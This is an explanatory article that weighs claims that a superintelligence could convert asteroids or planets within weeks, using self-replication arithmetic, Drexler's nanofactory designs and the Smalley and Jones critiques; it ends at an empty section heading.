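# Molecular nanotechnology and the claim that a superintelligence could convert asteroids or planets within weeks

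## What the fast estimates claim

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which molecule-sized machines would build products to atomic specification, including more such machines. Nobody has built a working system. It comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because some people forecast that a superintelligence would design these machines soon after it came into existence, send a few to an asteroid or planet, and let them copy themselves until they had turned most of the body into solar collectors, computers or other useful structures. In the boldest version of the forecast, this takes days or weeks. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, an essay that argues against the general picture, describes it as "almost the default way to colonize space" in futures that contain a superintelligence.

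The phrase "days or weeks" appears in serious published work, where it usually refers to something narrower than the time needed to take a planet apart.

### The machines

Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a population of them, that far outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work, including science and engineering. The definition covers only thinking, so a new superintelligence would start with the laboratories, robots and factories humans have already built. Much of the dispute about speed concerns how long it takes to get from knowing how to make a machine to having one.

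The idea of using very small machines for very large projects is older than the current interest in AI. In 1960, the mathematician Freeman Dyson discussed how a civilisation might dismantle Jupiter and use the material to surround the Sun and harvest its energy. He considered a solid shell mechanically impossible and had in mind a loose collection of many objects on independent orbits, usually called a Dyson swarm. Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) combined Dyson's scheme with molecular nanotechnology. Bradbury described a matrioshka brain as nested layers of computing hardware around a star, limited at the large end by the mass and energy of a solar system and at the small end by the ability to assemble materials atom by atom.

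In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call atom-by-atom assembly "atomically precise manufacturing" and define it as building atomically precise structures by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. They describe the goal as something like a 3D printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms. The central chemical step in most designs is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine positions a reactive molecule to make or break a particular bond. The usual building material is diamondoid, which is stiff and densely bonded like diamond.

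A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials and energy. A bacterium is a natural example. The definition covers more than the single microscopic robot that people tend to picture splitting in two. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly an automated economy could grow, argues that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. It considers it more plausible that a whole collection of machines in a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for others, could produce another such collection. Similarly, a nanofactory is a proposed fixed factory of molecular machines that makes large products and could make another nanofactory, without gathering its own raw materials or energy.

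A replicator can be large and can work without molecular nanotechnology. Forethought sketches an industrial expansion in three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then fully automated robot factories take over the physical work, and atomic-scale machines come last. Self-copying starts with the robot factories. Designers have a reason to keep shrinking the machines until they reach nanotechnology, because smaller things are generally faster to build.

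Self-copying matters in space because the projects are so large. Anders Sandberg, who has long written about very large engineering projects, calculated in *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?* (2016) how long it would take to build a shell around the Sun without it. A complete shell at the Earth's distance has an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, and a present-day solar cell factory produces perhaps 2 million square metres a year. At that rate, one factory would need about 140 million billion years, and a million factories would still need 140 billion, roughly ten times the age of the universe. No plausible number of ordinary factories would be enough, but factories that build more factories could be, because their output grows in proportion to the number that already exist.

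### Three lengths of time

Someone who says that a superintelligence could "do it in weeks" might have any of three durations in mind:

- **Development time** runs from the arrival of superintelligence to the first working replicator.
- **Doubling time** is how long a population of replicators, or an automated industry, takes to double its mass.
- **Conversion time** runs from the first working replicator at a body to the processing of some stated share of that body's mass.

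The time needed to invent a self-replicating machine, the time it takes to double, and the time needed to convert a planet can differ enormously. A bacterium-like machine might double in an hour and still take decades to invent. An industry that doubles every week needs well over a year to work through a planet. Yet people use "days or weeks" for all three, and readers can easily confuse one with another.

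In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought proposes "days or weeks" as the shortest doubling time a robot population could reach, by analogy with the breeding rates of animals. An automated industry might approach that limit after a long period of improvement. For the first self-copying robots, built with present physical technology, Forethought estimates in the main text a doubling time on the order of a year. It says that it has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions, and it does not claim there that anyone could dismantle a planet in weeks.

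MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that peak growth rates in industrial output could be "on the order of days or weeks", though they add that nobody can say for sure how fast the peak would be. Their rough guide to development time is much slower. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, possibly much less. If molecular nanotechnology is decades away at the human pace of research, that compression puts it some years after AI research takes off.

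Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, gave another estimate in the comments on his online forum essay about competition for control of the Solar System. A reader asked why he thought a Dyson swarm would take decades. Stone replied that an earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, which dismantles Mercury, had allowed five years to build each solar collector, "which is essentially the doubling time". He thought five years was far too long for an economy with advanced AI and robots. He imagined that turning asteroid material into finished collectors might take days to weeks, but he wanted to look into it further.

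Stone's figure of days to weeks covers one production step, the time it takes to turn a batch of rock into working hardware. Out of context, it sounds like a claim that asteroids could become solar collectors within weeks. In the same essay, he estimated that a full swarm would take more than 20 years and less than 60. He called that range the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject, so it deserves no great weight as a forecast, but it does show that he didn't expect a full swarm within weeks.

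Detailed engineering estimates might have clarified some of this, but few exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody has taken a detailed design for a future technology and asked how much sooner a large AI workforce could deliver it. The one public example it gives is Damon Binder's minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder finds that the system could double in a matter of weeks. This figure is also a doubling time, and it applies to solar power hardware that contains no molecular machines.

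The published figure closest to the popular claim comes from Bradbury, who, by Sandberg's account, calculated that the Sun's entire power output could take the Earth apart in 22 days. This is a conversion time for a whole planet, but it is an energy limit and assumes that enough collectors already surround the Sun to capture all that power. Sandberg started instead from a working plant with a few hundred square metres of collectors and got 78 days, then allowed about another year for moving the material into place. Neither calculation includes time for inventing the plant.

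No published source appears to give days or weeks for the whole sequence, from the arrival of superintelligence to a converted asteroid or planet. People who assert that timeline combine a short development time from one argument, a short doubling time from another, and a conversion time measured from when the equipment is already on site.

### Counting the doublings

The pieces fit together in a simple sum:

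> total time = development time + travel time + *n* × doubling time
>
> where *n* = log₂(target mass ÷ seed mass)

The seed is the first replicating equipment delivered to the site, and travel time is how long it takes to get there. The number of times the seed must double before its descendants weigh as much as the target is *n*, which is the base-2 logarithm of the target's mass divided by the seed's. Ten doublings multiply a mass by 1,024, so each factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings.

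Ten doublings multiply a replicator's mass by about a thousand, so a 1 kg seed needs about 40 doublings to reach 10^12 kg, roughly the mass of an asteroid 1 km across. It needs about 78 to reach the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10^23 kg. Mercury is hundreds of billions of times heavier than the asteroid but takes only about twice as many doublings, which is why people who believe in fast replicators talk so readily about converting planets.

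A three-week conversion (504 hours) allows about six and a half hours for each of the 78 doublings. That pace would have to hold from the first kilogram to the last, and the calculation leaves out any physical limits on energy or heat. The table gives the growth term alone for several doubling times.

| Doubling time | 1 km asteroid (40 doublings) | Mercury (78 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours | 11 days | 3 weeks |
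| 1 day | 40 days | 78 days |
| 1 week | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1 month | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 year | 40 years | 78 years |

Even if an industry doubled every day, the fast end of Forethought's range, converting Mercury would take eleven weeks. At one doubling a week, it would take a year and a half. Converting an asteroid in under three weeks would require a doubling time of about twelve and a half hours, which is shorter than any in Forethought's range.

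A bigger seed saves less time than one might expect. Stone's questioner proposed a starting colony of 10^9 kg, or a million tonnes of equipment, with a doubling time of one month, and estimated that it would take about four years to dismantle Mercury. This matches the formula, which gives 48 doublings. Starting with 10^9 kg instead of 1 kg saves 30 of 78 doublings, whereas cutting the doubling time from a month to a week would save three quarters of the time.

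A conversion time also depends heavily on when the clock starts, because exponential growth leaves nearly all the visible work to the end. The machines convert half the mass in the final doubling and 99% in the last seven. With a doubling time of one week, an observer watching Mercury through a telescope would see very little change for sixteen months, then see practically the entire planet disappear in seven weeks. The observer could truthfully report that the machines consumed a planet "in weeks", but that would leave out most of the conversion time. A conversion time therefore needs both a starting point and a stated share of the mass.

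The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed, but an industry that learns as it grows would speed up. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take eighteen months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. If the improvement never ran out, the total would stay under six years however many doublings the job required. Doublings of less than a week would come only near the end of the sixth year, because the early doublings take up most of the time. If the growth rate doubled after every one or every five doublings instead of every three, the limit would be two or ten years.

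Fast forecasts leave out travel time more often than any other term. Sandberg puts the natural timescale for moving something across one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, at about a year. He was describing how finished material would spread around the Sun, but a seed launched from Earth would have to travel distances of the same order. At ordinary speeds, the trip alone would take longer than these forecasts allow for the whole conversion, though a superintelligence could shorten it by using more energy.

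Development time is harder to estimate than either of the other terms, and how much it matters depends on them. If replicators double once a year, converting Mercury takes 78 years, and a five-year delay in inventing them adds little to the total. If they double once a day, conversion takes 78 days, and the completion date depends almost entirely on how long it takes to build the first replicator and get it to Mercury.

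## The case that molecular factories are physically possible

Proponents of molecular machines argue that nothing in known physics or chemistry rules them out. They have put most effort into answering the obvious objection that heat, which keeps every atom jiggling, might shake a machine's parts too far out of place for it to work. Their argument rests mostly on calculations, most of them done by a handful of people.

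### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

Proponents usually trace the idea to a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society in December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) described the control of things on a small scale as a field in which "an enormous amount can be done in principle". He extended the idea to arranging individual atoms but gave no design for a machine that could do it.

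The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that people who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery that held reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. That machinery could then build devices to complex atomic specifications, which would avoid the obstacles that conventional microtechnology faces as it shrinks. In 1986 Drexler used the name "assembler" for a device that could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*).

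Eric Drexler worked out the physics in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992), which is still the main technical statement of the case. The book covers thermal motion, errors, radiation damage and friction over several chapters before it describes bearings, pumps, motors and whole factories.

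Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle took up the work in 2000 and founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that had 25 participants in four countries by 2010. They concentrated on the chemistry, the least complete part of Drexler's account.

### Inside the factory

The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, plus small amounts of molecules containing elements such as oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. It would need electricity and cooling.

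Even purified gas contains stray molecules, and one of them in the wrong place could ruin a part. Drexler's design therefore sorts the feedstock at the entrance. A rotor sits in the factory wall with pockets around its rim, each shaped to bind one kind of molecule. As the rotor turns, each pocket picks up a molecule outside, carries it inside, and changes shape to release it. Some wrong molecules still get through, so several rotors work in series, each removing most of the contaminants the last one missed. The molecules leave the final rotor in an orderly stream.

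The factory then has to make these molecules reactive. It attaches each one to a carrier and changes it, one reaction at a time, until an atom with an unsatisfied bond is exposed at the end. The carrier and its exposed atom form a tool tip. One of the simplest tips removes hydrogen. It ends in a carbon atom that holds hydrogen more tightly than a diamond surface does, so when the machine presses the tip against a hydrogen atom on the surface, the hydrogen moves to the tip. This leaves a bare site where another tip can deposit carbon. The machine builds a part by repeating such steps at chosen positions.

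MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that chemists mix solutions and arrange conditions so that the molecules' own attractions bring them together in the right way. A molecular factory would instead use tips so reactive that they would bond to almost anything they touched, and it would rely on position to determine which reaction occurs. Most designs therefore put the work in a vacuum, where there is no stray gas or liquid and the tip meets only the atom that the machine brings to it.

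A tip that has taken a hydrogen atom can't take another, and a tip that has delivered its carbon is empty. The factory must withdraw each used tip and recharge it with further reactions before the next cycle. Recharging is as important as building, because without it the factory would stop after using each tip once.

Drexler proposed two kinds of machine to carry the tips. Mills carry them on belts and rollers, so that each tip meets a passing workpiece at the same point and performs the same reaction every time. Manipulators are arms of about four million atoms each that can be programmed for different products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a factory, based on Drexler's work of 1991–92, in which mills make small blocks and manipulators join them in stages. Together the machines can make every part of another factory, although no single machine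 can copy itself.

The stages are necessary because a single arm would take too long to build anything large. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) points out that a machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. A useful factory would run vast numbers of small machines in parallel and combine their output. If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, twenty stages would turn blocks 100 nanometres across into a product about 10 centimetres across.

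Working in stages also limits the harm from mistakes. A system that detects a bad reaction can stop before the damage spreads, and the factory can discard a faulty block before building it into something bigger. The Nanofactory Collaboration suggests that several redundant small lines could feed each larger one, so that no single failure halts production.

### How far heat moves the tip

All of this assumes that a machine can hold a tip where it wants it. Drexler's central calculation treats the tip as a weight on a spring, with the arm as the spring. The arm's stiffness, *k*ₛ, is the sideways force needed per unit of displacement, so pushing the tip a distance *x* off target takes an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*². Heat supplies energy at random. A standard result in physics gives a spring an average of ½*kT* of this energy in each direction of motion, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*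 is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement, σ:

> σ = √(*kT* ÷ *k*ₛ)

At room temperature, *kT* is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the tip typically strays by less than a seventh of a bond length.

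The formula leaves out quantum effects, which matter for very small motions. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), a reference book on medical nanorobots, puts the resulting error at under about 10% near room temperature for displacements above 0.01 nanometres. The displacement here is twice that, so the approximation is good enough.

A small typical displacement isn't sufficient, because a machine that places trillions of atoms will also run into rare large ones. The chance that heat has pushed the tip sideways by at least a distance *d* at a given instant is:

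> *P* = exp(−*k*ₛ*d*² ÷ 2*kT*)

For a full bond length and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the energy is about 29 times *kT*, and *P* is about 4 × 10^-13. *P* depends exponentially on stiffness, so modest changes in stiffness change *P* enormously.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement (nm) | Chance of being a full bond length off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 3 in 4 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1 in 30 million |
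| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 12 | 0.019 | 1 in 800 trillion |

The top row is roughly the stiffness that *Nanomedicine* gives for atoms that touch without bonding. A tool held that loosely would be useless, which is why the designs use diamondoid. The second row is Drexler's estimate for the sideways stiffness of the slender hydrogen-removing tip. Mounting that tip on an arm with a stiffness of 10 would reduce the combined stiffness to 3.75, because both would bend, and raise the chance of a bond-length displacement to about 1 in 46,000. A stiffer arm can't make up for a flexible tip, so Drexler suggested bracing the tip's base.

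In addition to using the spring formula, *Nanosystems* models how the energy of two reacting molecules changes as they approach each other. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler anticipated an error rate of 10^-15 per operation for mature systems and thought that a minimal early assembler could tolerate 10^-8. The spring formula gives about 10^-15 at a stiffness of 12, so the rate for mature systems is at least consistent with ordinary physics if the machine is fairly stiff.

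However, that agreement depends on counting only displacements of a full bond length as errors. If the tip could react with the wrong atom after straying half as far, the chance of an error at a stiffness of 10 would be about 1 in 1,300. The true error rate depends on where the nearest unwanted reaction could occur and how easily it happens, which a designer has to work out separately for each reaction. Stiffness also doesn't prevent a correctly positioned tip from failing to react.

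The error rate limits how large a product the factory could make without flaws. Drexler's minimal assembler would contain about 20 million atoms. With one operation per atom and an error rate of 10^-8, about four in five copies would be perfect. At 10^-15, about one copy in 50 million would have a flaw. But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even at the lower rate it would have around 50 billion errors. Any large product would therefore have some atoms out of place, and would need enough spare parts to keep working despite them.

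Errors would also accumulate after construction. Cooling the machine to liquid-nitrogen temperature would roughly halve thermal displacement. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* identifies background radiation as the hardest source of damage to reduce, and this matters more in space than on Earth.

### A set of reactions for diamond

A molecular factory needs reactions that work as well as a steady arm, and in 2007 Freitas and Merkle finished a three-year project to compute them. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the project produced 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips that could build diamond and graphene, the sheet form of carbon that rolls up into nanotubes. The set could also make all nine tips and recharge them after use.

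This last property matters most for self-copying. If a set of tools can't make one of the tips it needs, growth stops when the outside supply of that tip runs out. Freitas and Merkle's set needs no outside supply of tips, at least on paper. It uses only carbon, hydrogen and germanium, and starts from simple molecules that industry already produces in bulk.

Freitas and Merkle analysed the reactions with density functional theory, a standard method for approximating how electrons behave and hence how much energy an arrangement of atoms has. A favourable reaction should lower the energy without a large barrier on the way. They also looked for plausible ways each step could go wrong, such as a tip bonding to a neighbouring atom or rearranging itself before it delivered its load. Their analysis is much more specific than a general claim that suitable chemistry must exist.

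Still, their calculations covered one reaction at a time between small groups of atoms, not a working mill running millions of cycles. In their 2008 paper on the set, Freitas and Merkle also expected high reliability at 80 kelvin, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but only moderate reliability at room temperature. Moderate reliability is far worse than one error in 10^15, so the reaction set doesn't establish Drexler's rate for a room-temperature factory, though it does give experimenters specific reactions to try.

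### What living cells show

Proponents also point out that molecular factories already exist. The ribosomes in every living cell are molecular machines that make proteins by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Freitas and Merkle compare the assembler to a ribosome in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A cell contains everything needed to make more ribosomes, and it copies itself from simple raw materials. Zyvex, an early molecular nanotechnology company, calls life "empirical proof" that molecular machines work.

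Products with complex molecular structures don't have to be expensive if they can make copies of themselves. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a potato, which contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet costs less than a dollar a pound because it can make more potatoes with some soil, water, air and sunlight.

This is a strong argument against the claim that programmable molecular manufacturing is impossible in general, but it supports Drexler's particular machines less well. Ribosomes work in water, where molecules reach them by drifting randomly. They join a small set of amino acids with a single type of bond, making a chain that folds into shape mostly by itself. They insert a wrong amino acid roughly once per thousand to ten thousand, and cells survive by tolerating or destroying the bad copies. No known organism builds diamond machinery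 in a vacuum with error rates near 10^-15 per step.

The Nanofactory Collaboration stresses that factories built from DNA, other biological molecules or whole organisms are possible but couldn't make products approaching the strength, stiffness and temperature range of the diamondoid products it proposes. The further a product's properties are from those of biological materials, the less evidence cells provide that anyone can make it.

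Biology gives more direct support to Drexler's proposed route. His 1981 paper proposed starting with designed proteins, which ribosomes can already make. The last part of *Nanosystems* works backwards from a diamondoid factory through simpler systems, some in liquid, to molecules that biotechnology or ordinary chemistry could produce. Cells could thus supply the first tools, though not the last ones. Freitas and Merkle preferred to build diamond directly with scanning microscope tips, which would skip the intermediate machines but require the hardest chemistry at the start.

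### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. In *Nanosystems* he uses the term "theoretical applied science" and devotes an appendix to its methods. It uses established science to study devices that nobody can yet build. The designer picks materials and mechanisms that existing models can describe, leaves large safety margins, and asks whether the device would still work. Early rocket theorists similarly worked out how to reach orbit decades before anyone could build the rocket.

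An exploratory design doesn't have to be the best one. If a clumsy but well-understood machine would work, future engineers can do at least that well and may do much better. The designer can also leave out details that don't affect whether the machine would work. Someone can show that a bearing would turn without knowing how to mass-produce it, just as an engineer can calculate the strength of a bridge without knowing who will build it.

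A proponent needs only one workable design to show that molecular factories are possible, while a critic has to rule out every design to show that they are impossible. But every necessary part of the proponent's design has to work. A factory with excellent arms would still fail if it had no reliable way to recharge its tips. The thermal calculation removes one general objection, but it can't rule out a failure that nobody thought to model.

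In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the field at the request of Congress. The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes its conclusion that the attainable reaction cycles, error rates, speeds and efficiencies were difficult to predict reliably. The committee knew of no verifiable experiments that would support such a prediction, and it recommended experiments to test the theoretical models. That verdict is reasonable, because the calculations make molecular manufacturing a serious technical possibility but leave its performance uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Chemists such as Richard Smalley went further and argued that the proposed reactions wouldn't work at all.

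Exploratory engineering also gives little guidance on how to build the first machine. A design for a finished factory may use parts that only another such factory could make. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first comprehensive description of an experimental pathway to a working nanofactory appeared in 2025, more than thirty years after *Nanosystems*. A proof that such factories are possible therefore puts no upper limit on how long a superintelligence would take to develop one.

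### From roaming replicators to fixed factories

Many advocates of molecular nanotechnology long ago moved away from the idea of a microscopic robot that copies itself. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, says more recent studies have emphasised the advantages of desktop nanofactories over microscopic self-replicating machines. It cites *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), in which Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories can be productive without moving about or living off natural resources, and that leaving out those abilities would avoid the danger of runaway replicators.

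The change was partly one of emphasis, since Drexler had described a factory of cooperating machines by 1992. Even his minimal assembler, described in *Nanosystems*, could not operate on its own, because it relied on externally generated sound waves for power and instructions.

A nanofactory on Earth can rely on other industries for mining and refining, but one on an asteroid would need its own equipment for both. The factory needs purified small molecules, and an asteroid supplies mixed rock, metal and perhaps ice. Other machines would have to dig up and crush the material, separate the elements and turn some of the carbon into a suitable feedstock. The site would also need a power supply and a way to get rid of heat. Space already provides a vacuum, though dust and escaping gas could contaminate it near a mine.

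By the definitions used here, the replicator on an asteroid would therefore be the whole industrial site, which would have to copy its mines, refineries, power plant and control computers as well as the nanofactory. Such a site could easily lack something it needs. For example, the tips in Freitas and Merkle's reaction set contain germanium, which is only a trace element in most rock. The factory would need very little of it, but a site that couldn't extract any would eventually run out of tips.

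Proponents reasonably reply that the nanofactory could make much of the other equipment itself, since a machine that can build almost anything out of diamondoid can presumably build drills, pumps and solar collectors. The seed would be heavier than a single microscopic robot, but its weight would matter less than its doubling time. If the nanofactory could copy itself in an hour but the mine and refinery took a month to produce enough feedstock for another complete site, the colony would double about once a month.

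## The case that such machines would not work as designed

Most critics of molecular nanotechnology accept that molecular machines can exist, because living cells are full of them. They object to the rigid, dry, programmable machines that Drexler designed. A few say that chemistry rules those machines out. Others think a working molecular factory would have to be much more like a cell, and some say only that nobody has shown the designs would work. People on both sides often treat evidence for one of these conclusions as if it settled another.

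### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known argument that such machines are impossible appears in Richard Smalley's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes. *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (Finney, 2001) reproduces the core of his argument.

Smalley argued that the electrons holding an atom in place respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts a new atom must control its neighbours too. He supposed that this would take a separate arm for each atom. The reaction happens in a region about a nanometre across, and a cube of diamond that size contains only about 176 atoms. Since the arms are themselves made of atoms, they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that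 the atoms of an arm would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place. He considered both problems unavoidable and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

Drexler replied in an open letter that none of his designs had such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes this letter and three others between the two men. Drexler's machines would position whole reactive molecules. The atoms in each molecule are already held together by bonds, the same stickiness that Smalley counted as an obstacle, so they don't need his extra fingers to hold them.

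Drexler also proposed a way for a tool to release the atom it carries. A drawing published with the letters shows a tool holding a carbon atom by a double bond. The tool pushes the carbon into a strained bond on the workpiece, and the carbon attaches there. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half. This works only if the bond to the tool breaks before the new bonds to the workpiece do, so the designer has to choose the molecules carefully.

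Ribosomes are evidence against the finger argument because they build proteins accurately enough to keep cells alive without a separate grip for each atom. Smalley conceded in his first reply that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like enzymes or ribosomes. The finger argument therefore fails against the machines Drexler proposed, and Smalley moved on to a better argument.

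### Water and the short list

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He said that enzymes work only in water and so can't build anything unstable in water. Biology makes wood and bone but not crystals of silicon, steel, copper or titanium. A machine that relied on enzymes would have the same limits, and one without them would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

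Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning arms would do what a solvent and random motion do in a test tube, and groups of atoms next to the reaction site would provide the solvent's chemical effects. The machine could also hold two molecules in the best position while they collided more than a trillion times a second, until they reacted. He expected about a million reliable steps per second.

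Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was weak. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without it, including by deposition from vapour. In a letter of June 2004, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the claim. But vapour deposition doesn't control where each molecule lands, so it doesn't show that a tool working without water can pick out a single site.

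Smalley made his strongest point in his last letter. When two molecules react, all the atoms near the new bond shift together. Twenty atoms have 60 coordinates, three each, while a rigid arm controls only six, three for position and three for angle. Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

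Six controls can be enough, because the remaining atoms settle towards lower energy by themselves. For each reaction, the designer has to find a starting position from which they settle into the right product. Freitas and Merkle did this on paper for their diamond-building reactions. Their list covers only three elements, but for a factory that copies itself, including every necessary reaction matters more than having a long list. Only experiments can show whether those reactions work as reliably as the factory needs, and the 2003 letters contain none from either side.

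### Cells as the better model

The same issue of Scientific American carried a second critique, by the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. *The Evolution of Nanomachinery* (csy, 2001), a short notice on the website Slashdot, summarised him as arguing that the answers would come from biology and chemistry, not mechanical engineering.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, developed that idea in a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005 (transcribed in Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005, *Nanotechnology*). He agreed that cells prove sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible. But cells work on different principles from a pump or a clock. At the nanoscale, in warm water, drag and random collisions dominate, and inertia hardly matters. Drexler's designs use stiff materials to resist this random motion, whereas living things exploit it. Muscle proteins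 change shape because water molecules hit them, and sticky parts jostle about until they fit together into complex structures.

John Storrs Hall, chief scientist at the simulation company Nanorex, drew the opposite conclusion from the same biology. He argued that mechanical engineering must suit the nanoscale unusually well if evolution used it there and nowhere else. Cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers, and the enzyme ATP synthase has a rotating shaft driven by an electric motor.

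Both descriptions of ATP synthase are accurate, since it has a shaft and is also a floppy protein in warm water. It shows that rotary machines can work at this scale, but not that they would work if built from diamond in a vacuum. Jones limited his own argument to water at about room temperature, and he said he could imagine Drexler's technology working in an ultrahigh vacuum at 3 kelvin. But a busy factory couldn't stay that cold, because at 3 kelvin even an ideal radiator sheds only about five millionths of a watt per square metre.

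Hall argued that stiff machines are also preferable because people can design them. He thought humans weren't smart enough to design anything like the inside of a cell, but could manage gears and bearings. A superintelligence might not have that limitation, and would then have less reason to insist on the machinery Drexler chose.

### Jones's engineering problems

In December 2005, Jones restated his doubts as research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Jones, 2005). Most of the questions concern whole machines, and calculations for a single tip or reaction provide little information about those.

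Molecular gears might not keep their designed shape, because the designs combine a lot of surface with strained bonds. Atoms at a freshly exposed surface have unsatisfied bonds and often shift into a new pattern. Small diamond clusters, for example, can acquire a skin of graphite-like carbon. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gives adamantane as a counterexample. This ten-carbon piece of diamond, with hydrogen on its outer bonds, melts at 270°C and recrystallises without turning into graphite.

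Hydrogen stabilises many diamond surfaces, but the factory has to remove some of that hydrogen whenever it adds carbon, so parts have to be stable while half-built as well as when finished. Jones expected compact clusters to cause less trouble than elaborate shapes. When a supporter cited a computational study of placing pairs of carbon atoms, Jones answered that it covered a single step and didn't show whether the gears, finished or partly built, would hold together.

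Drexler's thermal calculation covers the position of a single tip. Jones accepted it as necessary but doubted that it was sufficient, because a working machine has many moving parts attached to supports that also vibrate. The simulations he had seen fixed some atoms in place, which a real machine couldn't do. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* contains the reply that scanning microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. Those tips are attached to an instrument vastly larger and heavier than a molecular gearbox, so the comparison is better evidence for the precision of a single arm than for that of a complete mechanism.

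A moving part can lose energy to friction when it stretches its bonds far enough to turn some of its intended motion into random vibration, which is heat. Jones said that Drexler's friction estimates were much lower than the results of detailed simulations wherever the two could be compared directly. The heat would also make unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange, so friction and surface instability could be a serious problem together even if each were tolerable alone.

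Hall replied at Nottingham that a bad design might overheat in milliseconds but a good one could be well over 99% efficient. His own simulated planetary gear could exceed 90%. The difference compounds in a machine with many stages. Ten stages at 99% would deliver 90% of the energy put in, while ten at 90% would deliver 35% and turn the rest into heat. Freitas and Merkle add that designers have known about friction and sticking at small scales since at least 1959 and have modelled individual parts to account for both. That answers the charge that they simply shrank ordinary machinery, but the modelled figures still need testing.

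*Nanosystems* outlines an electrostatic motor that needs two conducting materials and a precise gap through which electrons tunnel. Jones wanted a design that specified every atom, because metal surfaces are especially unstable and small changes in the gap alter the current enormously. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, pointed to an existing motor, a gold rotor turning on nested carbon nanotubes. Its builders made it by etching and used electrodes much larger than molecules. It shows that a hard nanoscale bearing can turn, but it doesn't provide a motor design that the factory could copy atom by atom.

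The factory has to take in raw materials without letting in stray water or oxygen. Jones noted that biological pumps are flexible and let some wrong molecules through, and he asked for a rigid pump that excluded contaminants with 100% efficiency. That standard was too strict, because a factory only needs to keep failures to a tolerable number. Jones later acknowledged in the comments that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis.

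Suppose the gas starts with one stray molecule per million, and each sorting rotor lets through one stray in a thousand. After four rotors, the acetylene needed for a kilogram of diamond would still contain about 25 million strays. Seven rotors would cut that to one stray per 40 kilograms. But this assumes that slipping past one rotor makes a molecule no more likely to slip past the next. A contaminant that closely resembles acetylene might pass all seven, so the rotors would have to test for different features. Some contamination would also bypass the rotors. Forrest acknowledged that hydrogen diffuses through diamondoid and that cosmic rays would occasionally knock out a conveyor.

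None of these problems proves that the machines can't work. The Nanofactory Collaboration has included Jones's concerns in its list of unsolved technical challenges, which suggests that the disagreement is mostly about how hard these problems are to solve.

### Moriarty, Phoenix and the missing experiment

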